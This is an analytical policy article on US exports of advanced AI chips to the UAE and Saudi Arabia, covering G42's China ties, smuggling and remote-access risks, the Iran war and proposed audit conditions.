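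In return, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as" its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). At Jensen Huang's price of $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, matching the full campus would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. Because the UAE can meet the pledge by financing data centers, it is unclear how much of that money must be Emirati. Reuters later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

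The first project under the agreement was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus. Its partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised that 200 megawatts would follow in 2026. He also described a "Regulated Technology Environment", under which Emirati companies that buy controlled technology accept regular audits, checks by outside firms and supervision by both governments. Reuters put the cost of the cluster at $30 billion, little more than half of Huang's estimate for a gigawatt, so the figure probably leaves out some of the chips.

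Neither government announced how many chips the UAE could have. The White House and the Commerce Department did not mention the 500,000 a year that Reuters' sources had reported, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The research firm SemiAnalysis described this as a guaranteed quota and reported that G42 would keep 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year, for its own use. If those were GB300s, one year of G42's share would be about five times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year ceiling for the whole country.

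### Six months without approvals

In the week of the tour, BIS reminded companies that the announced deals still needed its approval. It had not yet approved the shipments in July 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Officials disagreed about whether the delay mattered. Some wanted to move quickly because Huawei was trying to export Ascend chips to the region. They feared Huawei would win customers with small orders and ship larger volumes later. Others worried that large exports of American chips could help Beijing. They argued that Nvidia's dominance gave Washington the leverage to demand stronger security at overseas data centers.

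American companies got some export licenses before Gulf companies did. Microsoft said it had obtained licenses in September 2025 to ship GB300s to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 7,500 GB300s by the processing measure BIS uses. G42 and Humain got their approvals, for up to 35,000 each, on November 19.

The day before, at the White House, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the Saudi case, saying the kingdom had a huge need for computing power and would spend about $50 billion on chips in the short term. Huang had estimated that each gigawatt requires about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, so $50 billion would equip about 1.4 gigawatts, 16 times what the Commerce Department authorized for Humain the next day.

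Supporters of the approvals valued the precedent more than the number of chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called 35,000 chips modest beside the roughly 500,000 needed for a gigawatt (an estimate that allows almost nothing for cooling). But the institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the decision created the legal mechanism for a much larger buildup. It also expected American cloud companies to use the Gulf as a secure base for customers in Asia and Africa. The first prediction was partly confirmed in July 2026, eight months after the approvals, when a BIS rule removed the license requirement for G42. By then a first batch of next-generation American chips had reached the UAE, according to a statement by Al Otaiba linked in Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

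### What stands in December 2026

Khazna, G42's data center company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and is now testing the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers use it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported in June that the first phase should be operating before the end of the year, so Khazna has a few weeks left. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also due to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman.

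In Saudi Arabia, Humain announced 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia computing capacity in October 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The table converts the power capacity of these projects into a number of chips, at 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Project | Planned power | GB300s it could run | Position in early December 2026 |
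|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 megawatts | 80,000 | Buildings finished, commissioning starting |
| Stargate UAE, later stages | 800 megawatts | 320,000 | Preparations for the next phase starting |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 gigawatts | 1.6 million | Planned |
| Khazna's Ajman data center | 100 megawatts | 40,000 | Close to delivery |
| Humain's October 2026 expansion | 84 megawatts | 34,000 | Announced |

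The finished buildings are 4 percent of the campus and could hold 80,000 chips. If the UAE had imported chips at the reported rate since 2025, it would have about a million by now. The reported quota has therefore mattered less than the 2025 debate implied, because G42 and its partners have had far too little space to use it.

The war may slow the rest. Soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. It adds that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Two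 people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

Four of Reuters' sources said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Emirati officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters could not determine the cost of the changes, but burying and dispersing data centers is unlikely to make them cheaper or quicker to build.

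### Would the Gulf have bought from Huawei?

Huawei had few chips to offer when Washington made the 2025 decisions. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the company would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to buyers in China. Even if every one was a 910C, Huawei's best model at the time, which scores about 12,800 on BIS's processing measure, its total output would have been about 2.6 billion units. The UAE's reported annual order of 500,000 GB300s comes to at least 20 billion. Huawei could have filled only about an eighth of that order, even by sending the UAE every chip it made.

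From late 2023 to late 2025, Gulf buyers needed licenses for advanced American chips, and large approvals came only at the end. Yet when Malaysia considered Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI project in September 2026, Bloomberg called it the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If that is right, no Gulf government had done so in the two years when it was hardest to buy from Nvidia. But Gulf governments expected Washington to say yes eventually, and a permanent refusal might have changed their plans. Buyers also had another reason to avoid Ascend chips, because BIS had warned companies in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules.

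Nvidia points to its experience in China. Huang said in May 2025 that export controls there had failed and that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. The decline shows that a determined government with its own chip industry can replace some American supply. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no comparable chipmaker to protect, and Huawei must serve Chinese customers before it can serve Gulf buyers.

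The worry is more plausible now than it was in 2025. Huawei is trying to sell abroad, although most of what it has to show so far is plans:

- In June 2026 its cloud business was considering putting Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
- In September it was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027, and its products still trailed Nvidia's best.
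- On November 30 it opened its Ascend 950 computing clusters to overseas customers as a cloud service, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

The Malaysian project is small. At Huang's price, its $494 million budget would pay for about 9 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the first stage of Stargate UAE. Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. The cloud service may matter more to the Gulf, since customers can rent Huawei's chips without Huawei exporting any.

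Officials who feared that Huawei would lock in customers early were describing a risk for 2027 and later. Huawei could not have supplied the Gulf in 2025, so Washington could have bargained for longer that year without losing the region to it. This supports the officials who wanted to use Nvidia's lead to get stricter conditions. The approvals were not necessarily a mistake, though, since a government can reasonably want to win a customer before a competitor is ready.

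### How far chips tie a country to American technology

In March 2026 Sacks told the Hill & Valley Forum, a Washington technology conference, that letting the UAE buy powerful American chips had been a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Chip sales can have this effect because engineers write AI programs with Nvidia's software tools, and moving a large system to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code. A country that trains its engineers on one system and signs long cloud contracts has reasons to stay with it. It also depends on its supplier for repairs, updates and the next generation of chips, so Washington keeps some leverage after a sale.

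The tie is stronger for the chips than for everything built around them. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* noted that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which residents use for government services, relied on the cloud of the Chinese company Tencent. In Riyadh, Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. A ministry can keep its records with Tencent while G42 trains models on Nvidia chips.

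The article proposed that Washington make the deals conditional on replacing Chinese cloud services with American ones, at least in strategic areas. It considered a complete break with Chinese AI unrealistic. Such a condition would be unnecessary if sales alone displaced Chinese technology. The security provisions BIS published in the July 2026 rule do not include one, though the unpublished terms of the 2025 agreement may.

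### Who runs the clusters

Defenders of the sales often answer security questions by pointing to who would operate the data centers. Lutnick said in May 2025 that American companies would run the UAE's data centers and offer American-managed cloud services across the region. That week, an American official wrote on X that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with approved operators, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (The National, 2025). American companies would reportedly use four of every five chips.

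Different companies can own a data center's building, own its servers, control its administrator accounts and rent its computing time. At Stargate UAE, a G42 company built the data center, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Their role as operators is a meaningful safeguard because an operator can see who logs in and can cut off a customer. But G42 still controls the site, including who enters it, so the arrangement also depends on the physical security rules Al Otaiba described.

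American companies have a smaller role outside Stargate. The November 2025 approvals went directly to G42 and Humain. Of Humain's 84 new megawatts, 50 are for an American customer it has not named. That is 60 percent, well below four-fifths, and Humain will supply the computing even for that share. The July 2026 rule does not mention a split. If G42 must still leave four-fifths of the UAE's chips to American companies, the obligation is in terms the public has not seen. Nobody outside the governments and companies can say what share American companies run today.

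Sacks also argued that the chips are hard to steal. He said in July 2025 that people imagined them as diamonds in a briefcase, when they are closer to mainframe computers that inspectors can count. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the same point that August, saying that the racks weigh tons. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has gone further and said that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026). The weight of the racks does make them harder to smuggle, but the Justice Department alleged in March 2026 that three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, had tried to divert American AI servers to China. Counting racks also doesn't show who uses them over a network.

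### Gulf power and scarce chips

Gulf data centers add to American capacity if American companies have more chips than they can house and power at home, because the companies can then run the extra chips in Abu Dhabi. If chips are the bottleneck, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for data centers in Texas.

Power and buildings were certainly a constraint in late 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that fall that his biggest problem was a lack of powered buildings close to the electricity supply, and that he could end up with chips he could not plug in. But chips were short too. On November 19, 2025, the day of the G42 and Humain approvals, Nvidia reported its quarterly results and Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes.)

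The approvals were too small to change that. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia expected to ship 20 million processors of its two newest generations by the end of 2026. He counts two processors to a package, so this is about 5 million chips a year of the kind the approvals covered. The 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain together are about 1.4 percent of one year's supply. The reported quota of 500,000 a year would be about 10 percent, enough to noticeably affect American buyers at the back of the line.

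American companies lose little when the chips they use are in the Gulf. OpenAI can serve customers from Abu Dhabi as well as from Texas. Exports compete more directly with American demand when a Gulf company keeps the chips for its own cloud. Universities and start-ups, which order in small quantities, probably then wait longest. BIS asserted in its Federal Register notice that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it gave no figures and did not require the certification about American orders that it requires for sales to China.

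Gulf money is a stronger part of this case than Gulf electricity. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country would have to build much of that supply, just as an American utility would. Construction has not been obviously faster than in the US either. The first two buildings of the original Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which total about 200 megawatts, were running in September 2025, about 15 months after work began. G42 broke ground in May 2025, and its first two buildings were still being commissioned 19 months later. The war may explain part of the difference, but the risk of attack is now one of the drawbacks of building there.

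The Commerce Department also advertised the campus's location, within 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's population. For most uses this is a small advantage. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back through optical fiber, compared with about 115 milliseconds from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the difference, though the shorter delay could help with live speech or controlling machines.

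### The war with Iran

BIS cited Operation Epic Fury among its reasons for the July 2026 rule but did not describe the UAE's part in the operation. The UAE hosts American forces at Al Dhafra, and Iran aimed thousands of drones and missiles at the country in the first month of the war. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the Emiratis' "courage" that March, days before a delegation came to Washington to discuss the AI partnership. Ambassador Al Otaiba wrote the same month that the UAE would keep to its $1.4 trillion investment plan and meant to speed it up.

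Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had asked for chips for years, and after the Iran war began they went directly to the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They cited India, which became an American Major Defense Partner in 2016 and received better export terms when BIS moved it into Group A:5 in 2018. The UAE's upgrade came 22 months after its own designation. Welcoming the decision, Al Otaiba noted that only one other country is a Major Defense Partner. He also cited the $23.8 billion American trade surplus with the UAE, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026).

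Governments that take risks for the United States will be less willing to do so again if they get nothing for it, and other governments will notice. That principle is a sound basis for this part of the case, and it fits the military half of the rule well, because easier access to drones, satellites and defense equipment helps the UAE defend itself and the American troops it hosts.

This explanation fits the chips less well. India's upgrade had nothing to do with AI chips, which BIS did not yet control as a category. Bahrain also hosts American forces and came under Iranian attack, but BIS did not change its status in July. Unlike Bahrain, the UAE had a defense partnership, a 5-gigawatt campus, a promise to match its investments in the United States and much more money. In May 2025, before the war began, the American and Emirati governments had already struck a bargain that included the chips.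 The war probably affected its timing.

Sacks drew a different lesson from the war. He dismissed as "bogus" the claim that selling chips to the UAE was like selling them to China, and said he did not think Iran would be bombing the country's data centers if they served China. This inference is weak because the data centers Iran is known to have hit belonged to Amazon, and Iran had reason enough to attack an American company in a country that hosts American troops. Iran's targeting shows which side the UAE is on in the war, but little about who rents time on G42's servers, which Iranian commanders had no obvious way of knowing. That month Sacks also urged the administration to "declare victory and get out" of the war, Reuters reported on March 26, the day he announced he was leaving his White House post.

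Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran, but told the Journal that it had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure. Air defense and military bases are evidence of loyalty, but to judge security, BIS would need the results of the audits that Al Otaiba promised in 2025, which neither government has published.

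## The case for tighter limits on chips in the Gulf

Most supporters of tighter limits agree that the UAE is a valuable ally, but they worry that chips or computing time could still reach China through it. They also worry that Washington has trusted G42 based on checks the public cannot see. Both Republicans and Democrats make this argument, and it does not depend on whether officials' families have business in the Gulf.

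John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has been the most persistent advocate in Congress for tighter limits. When news of the UAE chip deal broke in May 2025, he called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" and recalled that his committee had raised concerns about G42 the year before, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

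Democrats on the committee had similar concerns. In January 2025 Moolenaar and the panel's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, were among lawmakers who wanted to deny advanced chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base. They also wanted to keep the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) away from countries that host Huawei's cloud, according to Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025). Either restriction could have applied to a Gulf state. Huawei's cloud business serves the Saudi government. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that American intelligence had spotted what looked like a Chinese military facility under construction at a port near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government stopped the work but said the site was not military.

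Few of these critics want an embargo. In a June 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar praised the UAE deal but said it should require chips to report their location, keep Chinese equipment, companies and citizens out of the data centers, and stop Emirati funds from investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

Former Biden administration officials objected more to the quantities. One said G42 had asked for about 200,000 chips for its partnership with Microsoft, plus at least 500,000 by 2026 that it would own and operate alone. Even officials who favored cooperation with the Gulf considered that a nonstarter, according to the May 2025 article *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. G42 can now buy that many without a license until its approval expires in April 2027.

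### G42's ties to China

G42 built its early business with Chinese partners. Huawei supplied servers and other equipment for its data centers, and in 2020 G42 and the genomics company BGI set up a large COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi. The US government has blacklisted Huawei and several BGI units over alleged ties to the Chinese state, which both companies dispute.

In November 2023 the New York Times described American efforts to separate G42 from these partners. Within two weeks G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023). G42 then removed the Huawei equipment it already had, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

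It is less clear what G42 gave up when it shed its Chinese investments. Its investment arm, 42XFund, had held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to Mattone's (2026) article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. G42 began selling such holdings in 2024. That July, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, a state-linked Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats, in their June 2026 staff report *American National Security for Sale*, cite this transfer as a sign that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. But G42 may simply have done what it promised, while Abu Dhabi kept assets it valued. Either way, the emirate kept a financial interest in Chinese technology, which is why Moolenaar's letter named Lunate.

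The most serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei, which China then used to improve its long-range air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that a 2022 American intelligence assessment had made this claim, which G42 called "false and defamatory". Senate Banking Democrats describe the technology as American, while Mattone leaves its origin open. The origin matters because sharing American technology without permission could have broken export law, while sharing G42's own work might not have.

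The government has published none of this intelligence. The Biden administration considered cutting G42 off from American chips by putting it on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist, but did not, and later approved chips for the Microsoft partnership. The Trump administration approved 35,000 chips for G42 less than four weeks after the Financial Times story. Officials in both administrations could presumably read the assessment. They may have doubted it, believed that newer safeguards had dealt with the problem, or decided that the relationship was worth the risk.

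G42 says it has changed. In October 2025, when only American companies had licenses for the UAE, a spokesperson cited "gold-standard" measures against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that to the best of his knowledge the company had cut its Chinese ties. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary on the UAE's new status inaccurate, according to Combs. These answers mostly concern what G42 does now, and the public cannot check what it did in 2022.

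### Smuggled chips

Chips can physically reach China if a buyer who is approved or raises no suspicion reports the servers as installed, then ships them on under a false description. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The House China committee reported in April 2026 that Chinese buyers use smuggling networks and shell companies, according to MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026).

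Trump administration officials have answered that server racks weigh tons, but a GB300 rack holds 18 trays of four chips each, and two people can carry a tray. A tray is less useful outside its rack, which supplies liquid cooling and fast connections to the other trays, though a determined buyer could work around that.

The public evidence of smuggling mostly involves Southeast Asia. Quartz (2026) reports that officials worried in May 2026 that Chinese companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips through foreign subsidiaries, with Malaysia as the example. In November BIS cited diversion risk when it imposed license requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UAE has a poor record with other goods, and BIS has blacklisted Emirati trading companies for supplying Iran and Russia. In *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns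 clients of significant export control and sanctions evasion risks in the UAE. No court or agency has publicly found that AI chips sold to G42 reached China.

G42 is also unlikely to smuggle chips. It is building a campus that needs about 2 million of them, and it could lose access to the remaining chips if it were caught with a few racks missing. A small trading company in Dubai has much less to lose, but it still needs a license for advanced chips under the July 2026 rule. Smuggling is therefore a better argument for hiring more inspectors than for taking G42 off the list.

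### Rented chips

A Chinese company that can rent computing power does not need to smuggle chips. It can open a cloud account through a subsidiary in a third country, upload its data to a cluster in Abu Dhabi, train a model there and download the result. Export controls apply to shipments of chips, and for years they barely covered customers who used the chips over a network. In May 2025, Fortune reported that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would stop UAE data centers from training Chinese models.

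In Congress, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would help cloud providers flag and report suspicious customers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Weeks earlier, Moolenaar had argued in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026) that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. On that view, a cloud provider can learn almost nothing about the risk from a subsidiary's address.

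On November 19, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license to supply advanced computing items anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in, or owned from, China or another arms-embargoed country. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance across all such customers, which is about 300 GB300s, or just over four racks.

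Three hundred GB300s are enough for a company to do useful research but far too few to train a leading model. At a third of their peak speed, they would need more than 12 years to complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

The rule covers G42 even though G42 no longer needs licenses for its chips. BIS placed the rule in Part 744 of the EAR, which still binds companies on the UAE list, as the July Federal Register notice warned. If Core42 planned to rent a thousand GB300s to ByteDance, its supplier would need a license for chips that it could otherwise ship without one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so Core42 could not install the chips for an Emirati bank and then switch them to a Chinese customer.

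Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule counts data centers together if they share work and operate as one system. That matters in the UAE, where the government may spread the Abu Dhabi campus over many sites.

A Chinese company could still rent 290 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 2,900. It could also rent through a company owned on paper by someone in Singapore. The rule depends on what suppliers know, and suppliers learn who the customers are mainly from the data center. G42's customer checks therefore matter more under this rule than its physical security.

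It is also unclear how eagerly BIS will enforce the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, and this one may have come from people who thought BIS was moving too slowly.

The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the older license requirements for Country Group D:4, so the license requirement for Saudi Arabia and Qatar no longer depends on a rule that BIS had stopped defending.

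### Stolen models and expertise

Weights are much easier to steal than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a credit card. Whoever has the file can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to drop its safety limits.

To serve a model from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep a copy of its weights there. Encryption protects the weights in storage and, with newer chips, while the model is running. But an attacker with physical access to the machines has more ways to steal the weights than one working over the internet, and G42 controls the site. Moolenaar's letter asked that companies train all frontier models in the United States and keep the weights "physically and legally under U.S. control". Under a strict reading, this would stop OpenAI from offering its best models from Stargate UAE and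 remove much of the reason to build it. Under a looser reading, the project could continue if American staff held the machines and the encryption keys.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the November 2026 rule deleted it. BIS had not been enforcing the control, so little changed in practice. The main protection for the weights is the American developers' own security, which they have strong commercial reasons to take seriously.

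Expertise is even harder to control. Engineers who learn to run 80,000 chips as one machine take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. If the missile assessment was right, G42 transferred knowledge to Huawei without shipping any chips, so counting racks would not have revealed it.

### Compute under another government and under fire

Moolenaar also warned that partners could become "independent centers of frontier AI development" and limit what the United States can do. He proposed that no country without a defense treaty should host more than 10 percent of the compute used to train frontier models worldwide, and that large American cloud companies should keep at least 51 percent of their advanced compute in the United States.

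He wanted Washington to set these limits in compute because chips improve, so a fixed number of them provides more compute every year. The reported UAE quota of 500,000 chips a year provides about two and a half times as much compute if filled with GB300s instead of H100s.

The quota is roughly 10 percent of Nvidia's yearly output, about what Moolenaar would allow. If the UAE used most of its chips to answer users' questions instead of training models, it would stay well below his limit. The agreement as reported was therefore not far outside what its best-known Republican critic would accept, provided the other conditions came with it, whereas the July rule sets no comparable numerical limit.

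The Emirati government could give its own ministries priority on the machines, turn away American inspectors or threaten to take over a site during a dispute. Washington could respond by withholding repairs, software and the next generation of chips, but the chips already installed would keep working for years. The July rule also lets the UAE's armed forces receive AI chips without a license. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to block arms sales to the country, citing reports that it was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies supplying the group.

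The war with Iran also showed that data centers in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. Iran has damaged three Amazon data centers there and threatened the Stargate site, though no strike on that site has been publicly reported. At Jensen Huang's price, each of the site's two finished 100-megawatt buildings would cost $5 billion to $6 billion with its equipment, while a long-range Iranian drone costs tens of thousands of dollars.

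How much this matters to American security depends on the number of chips. If Iran destroyed the first 80,000, OpenAI would lose a cluster equal to about 1.6 percent of Nvidia's annual output, and its investors would bear most of the cost. Two million chips would be 40 percent of annual output, so an attack on them could set back American AI companies or draw the United States further into a war to protect the chips.

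Protecting the campus from missiles could also make it harder to protect from theft. The Emirati plan to spread it over many sites, some underground, would mean more guards, more staff with access and more places for auditors to visit. After a strike, an operator could write off a hundred working chips among thousands of broken ones, and this would be hard to catch unless inspectors checked the wreckage by serial number.

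### Who watches G42

License conditions, such as customer screening, used to be the main safeguard against these risks. The chips G42 buys under the July rule don't require a license, so those conditions don't apply. The remaining safeguards are the agreements G42 has made elsewhere and the general end-use rules.

Microsoft's 2024 investment came with one such agreement. G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft got a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under what Microsoft called a binding agreement backed by both governments, according to the technology site TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft has the skills to audit G42, and a scandal there would threaten its own export licenses. But because Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and supplier, it may be reluctant to report problems, even though it will want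 to fix them.

In February 2026 G42 announced a compute assurance framework, a monitoring system for its data centers. At the hearing that month, Helberg said G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters to violate export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and said it might spread to Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on AI supply chains. Senate Banking Democrats objected that a company that wants more chips should not write the standards for getting them.

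Their objection is reasonable, though the system's design could resolve it. If the servers send raw records straight to American officials, G42 would have to falsify the records at the source to deceive them, and make them match the electricity bills and chip serial numbers. If officials see only a dashboard that G42 prepares, they are mostly relying on G42's word. Neither government has published enough to show which version they built.

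BIS would have to act on anything the system revealed. On July 15, 2026, five days after the UAE rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit's budget by 147 percent to pay for more staff and a larger overseas presence, according to Govly (2026), a service that tracks government business. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) contrasted G42's new access with Kessler's complaint that enforcement was understaffed. If the unit needs about two and a half times its current budget to enforce the rules, BIS was already short of staff when it gave up the power to review G42's purchases in advance.

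### What would make G42 American

G42 has been looking for a way to meet BIS's demand that it become a US company. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors and, two days later, that it was discussing the sale of a majority stake to American companies, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. G42 was also considering setting up a new company in the United States. It had made no final decision, and a representative declined to comment on the talks.

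Selling a majority of G42 to an American buyer might change less than it seems. Suppose an American private equity fund bought 51 percent of G42, Emirati investors kept the other 49 percent, and Abu Dhabi's state funds had supplied 40 percent of the American fund's money. Abu Dhabi would then hold about 69 percent of G42's economic value, 49 percent directly and 20 percent through the fund. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm that owns part of G42, already has financial ties to Abu Dhabi. The state fund Mubadala committed about $2 billion to Silver Lake in 2020 and also bought a small stake in the firm itself.

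This would still be a real change, because investors in a private equity fund normally have no vote on how it runs its companies. American managers would control G42 and answer to American courts for what it did. But those managers would have a reason to avoid displeasing Abu Dhabi, because they would hope it invested in their next fund. The buildings, the power supply and most of the staff would also still be in the UAE, under Emirati law.

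Control may be a better test than ownership. The Pentagon lets some foreign-owned companies do classified work under a proxy agreement, in which the foreign owner keeps the profits but hands its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. G42 could do something similar without selling a majority stake, with an American board that has the power to shut down servers, a compliance chief who reports to BIS and usage records stored in the United States. Such a company would be safer than one with 51 percent American ownership but without these safeguards.

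American ownership would make BIS less likely to want to remove G42 from the list, but BIS could still do so by amending the rule, as it can with any company, including an American one. TNW therefore overstated the protection when it described American ownership as the only structure that would not need renewing and said it "converts a licence into a property right".

### What would show that the conditions work

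There is no public case of G42 diverting chips, but that proves little, because the company has not had advanced chips of its own for long and there is no public audit. BIS approved G42's first large purchase in November 2025, and the first Stargate buildings are only now starting up.

Inspectors could start by comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips in the racks with those Nvidia and the server makers shipped. Electricity use provides a rough check between visits. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s draws about 66 megawatts at full load, so a lasting drop in power use with no fall in reported chip use would need explaining.

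Checking for hidden Chinese customers takes much finer records. The November rule's limit of 300 GB300s is less than 1 percent of G42's first approval and less than half a percent of the 80,000 chips that the first Stargate stage could hold, so auditors would have to match almost all the computing time to named customers and trace who owns those customers. They could also try to rent chips through shell companies and count how many attempts succeed.

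The governments could publish the results without revealing any secrets. They could release the number of chips inspected, the number missing, the share of test customers that G42 caught and what happened after each violation. A few reported violations, each followed by a penalty or a fix, would be more convincing than a report of none, since any operator with tens of thousands of chips and many customers will make mistakes. The obvious time to publish is before April 2027, when BIS may have to decide whether G42 deserves its place on the list.

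## The case that private payments compromised the decisions

Many Democrats and ethics groups object to the chip decisions because they believe the officials who decided what the UAE could buy had a private reason to approve the sales. Sheikh Tahnoon, whose companies wanted the chips, had become a business partner of President Trump's family and of the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. This objection has little to do with G42's security.

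The partnership runs through World Liberty Financial. The company and the president have admitted some facts about the partnership, and others appear in ethics and court filings. Some of the most important come only from newspapers, which relied partly on unnamed sources.

### A company with little to sell

Trump and his sons announced World Liberty in September 2024 with Witkoff, Witkoff's sons Zach and Alex, and two crypto entrepreneurs, Zachary Folkman and Chase Herro. They planned a platform for borrowing and lending digital currencies. At first their only product was a token called WLFI, whose holders could vote on some decisions but owned no part of the company.

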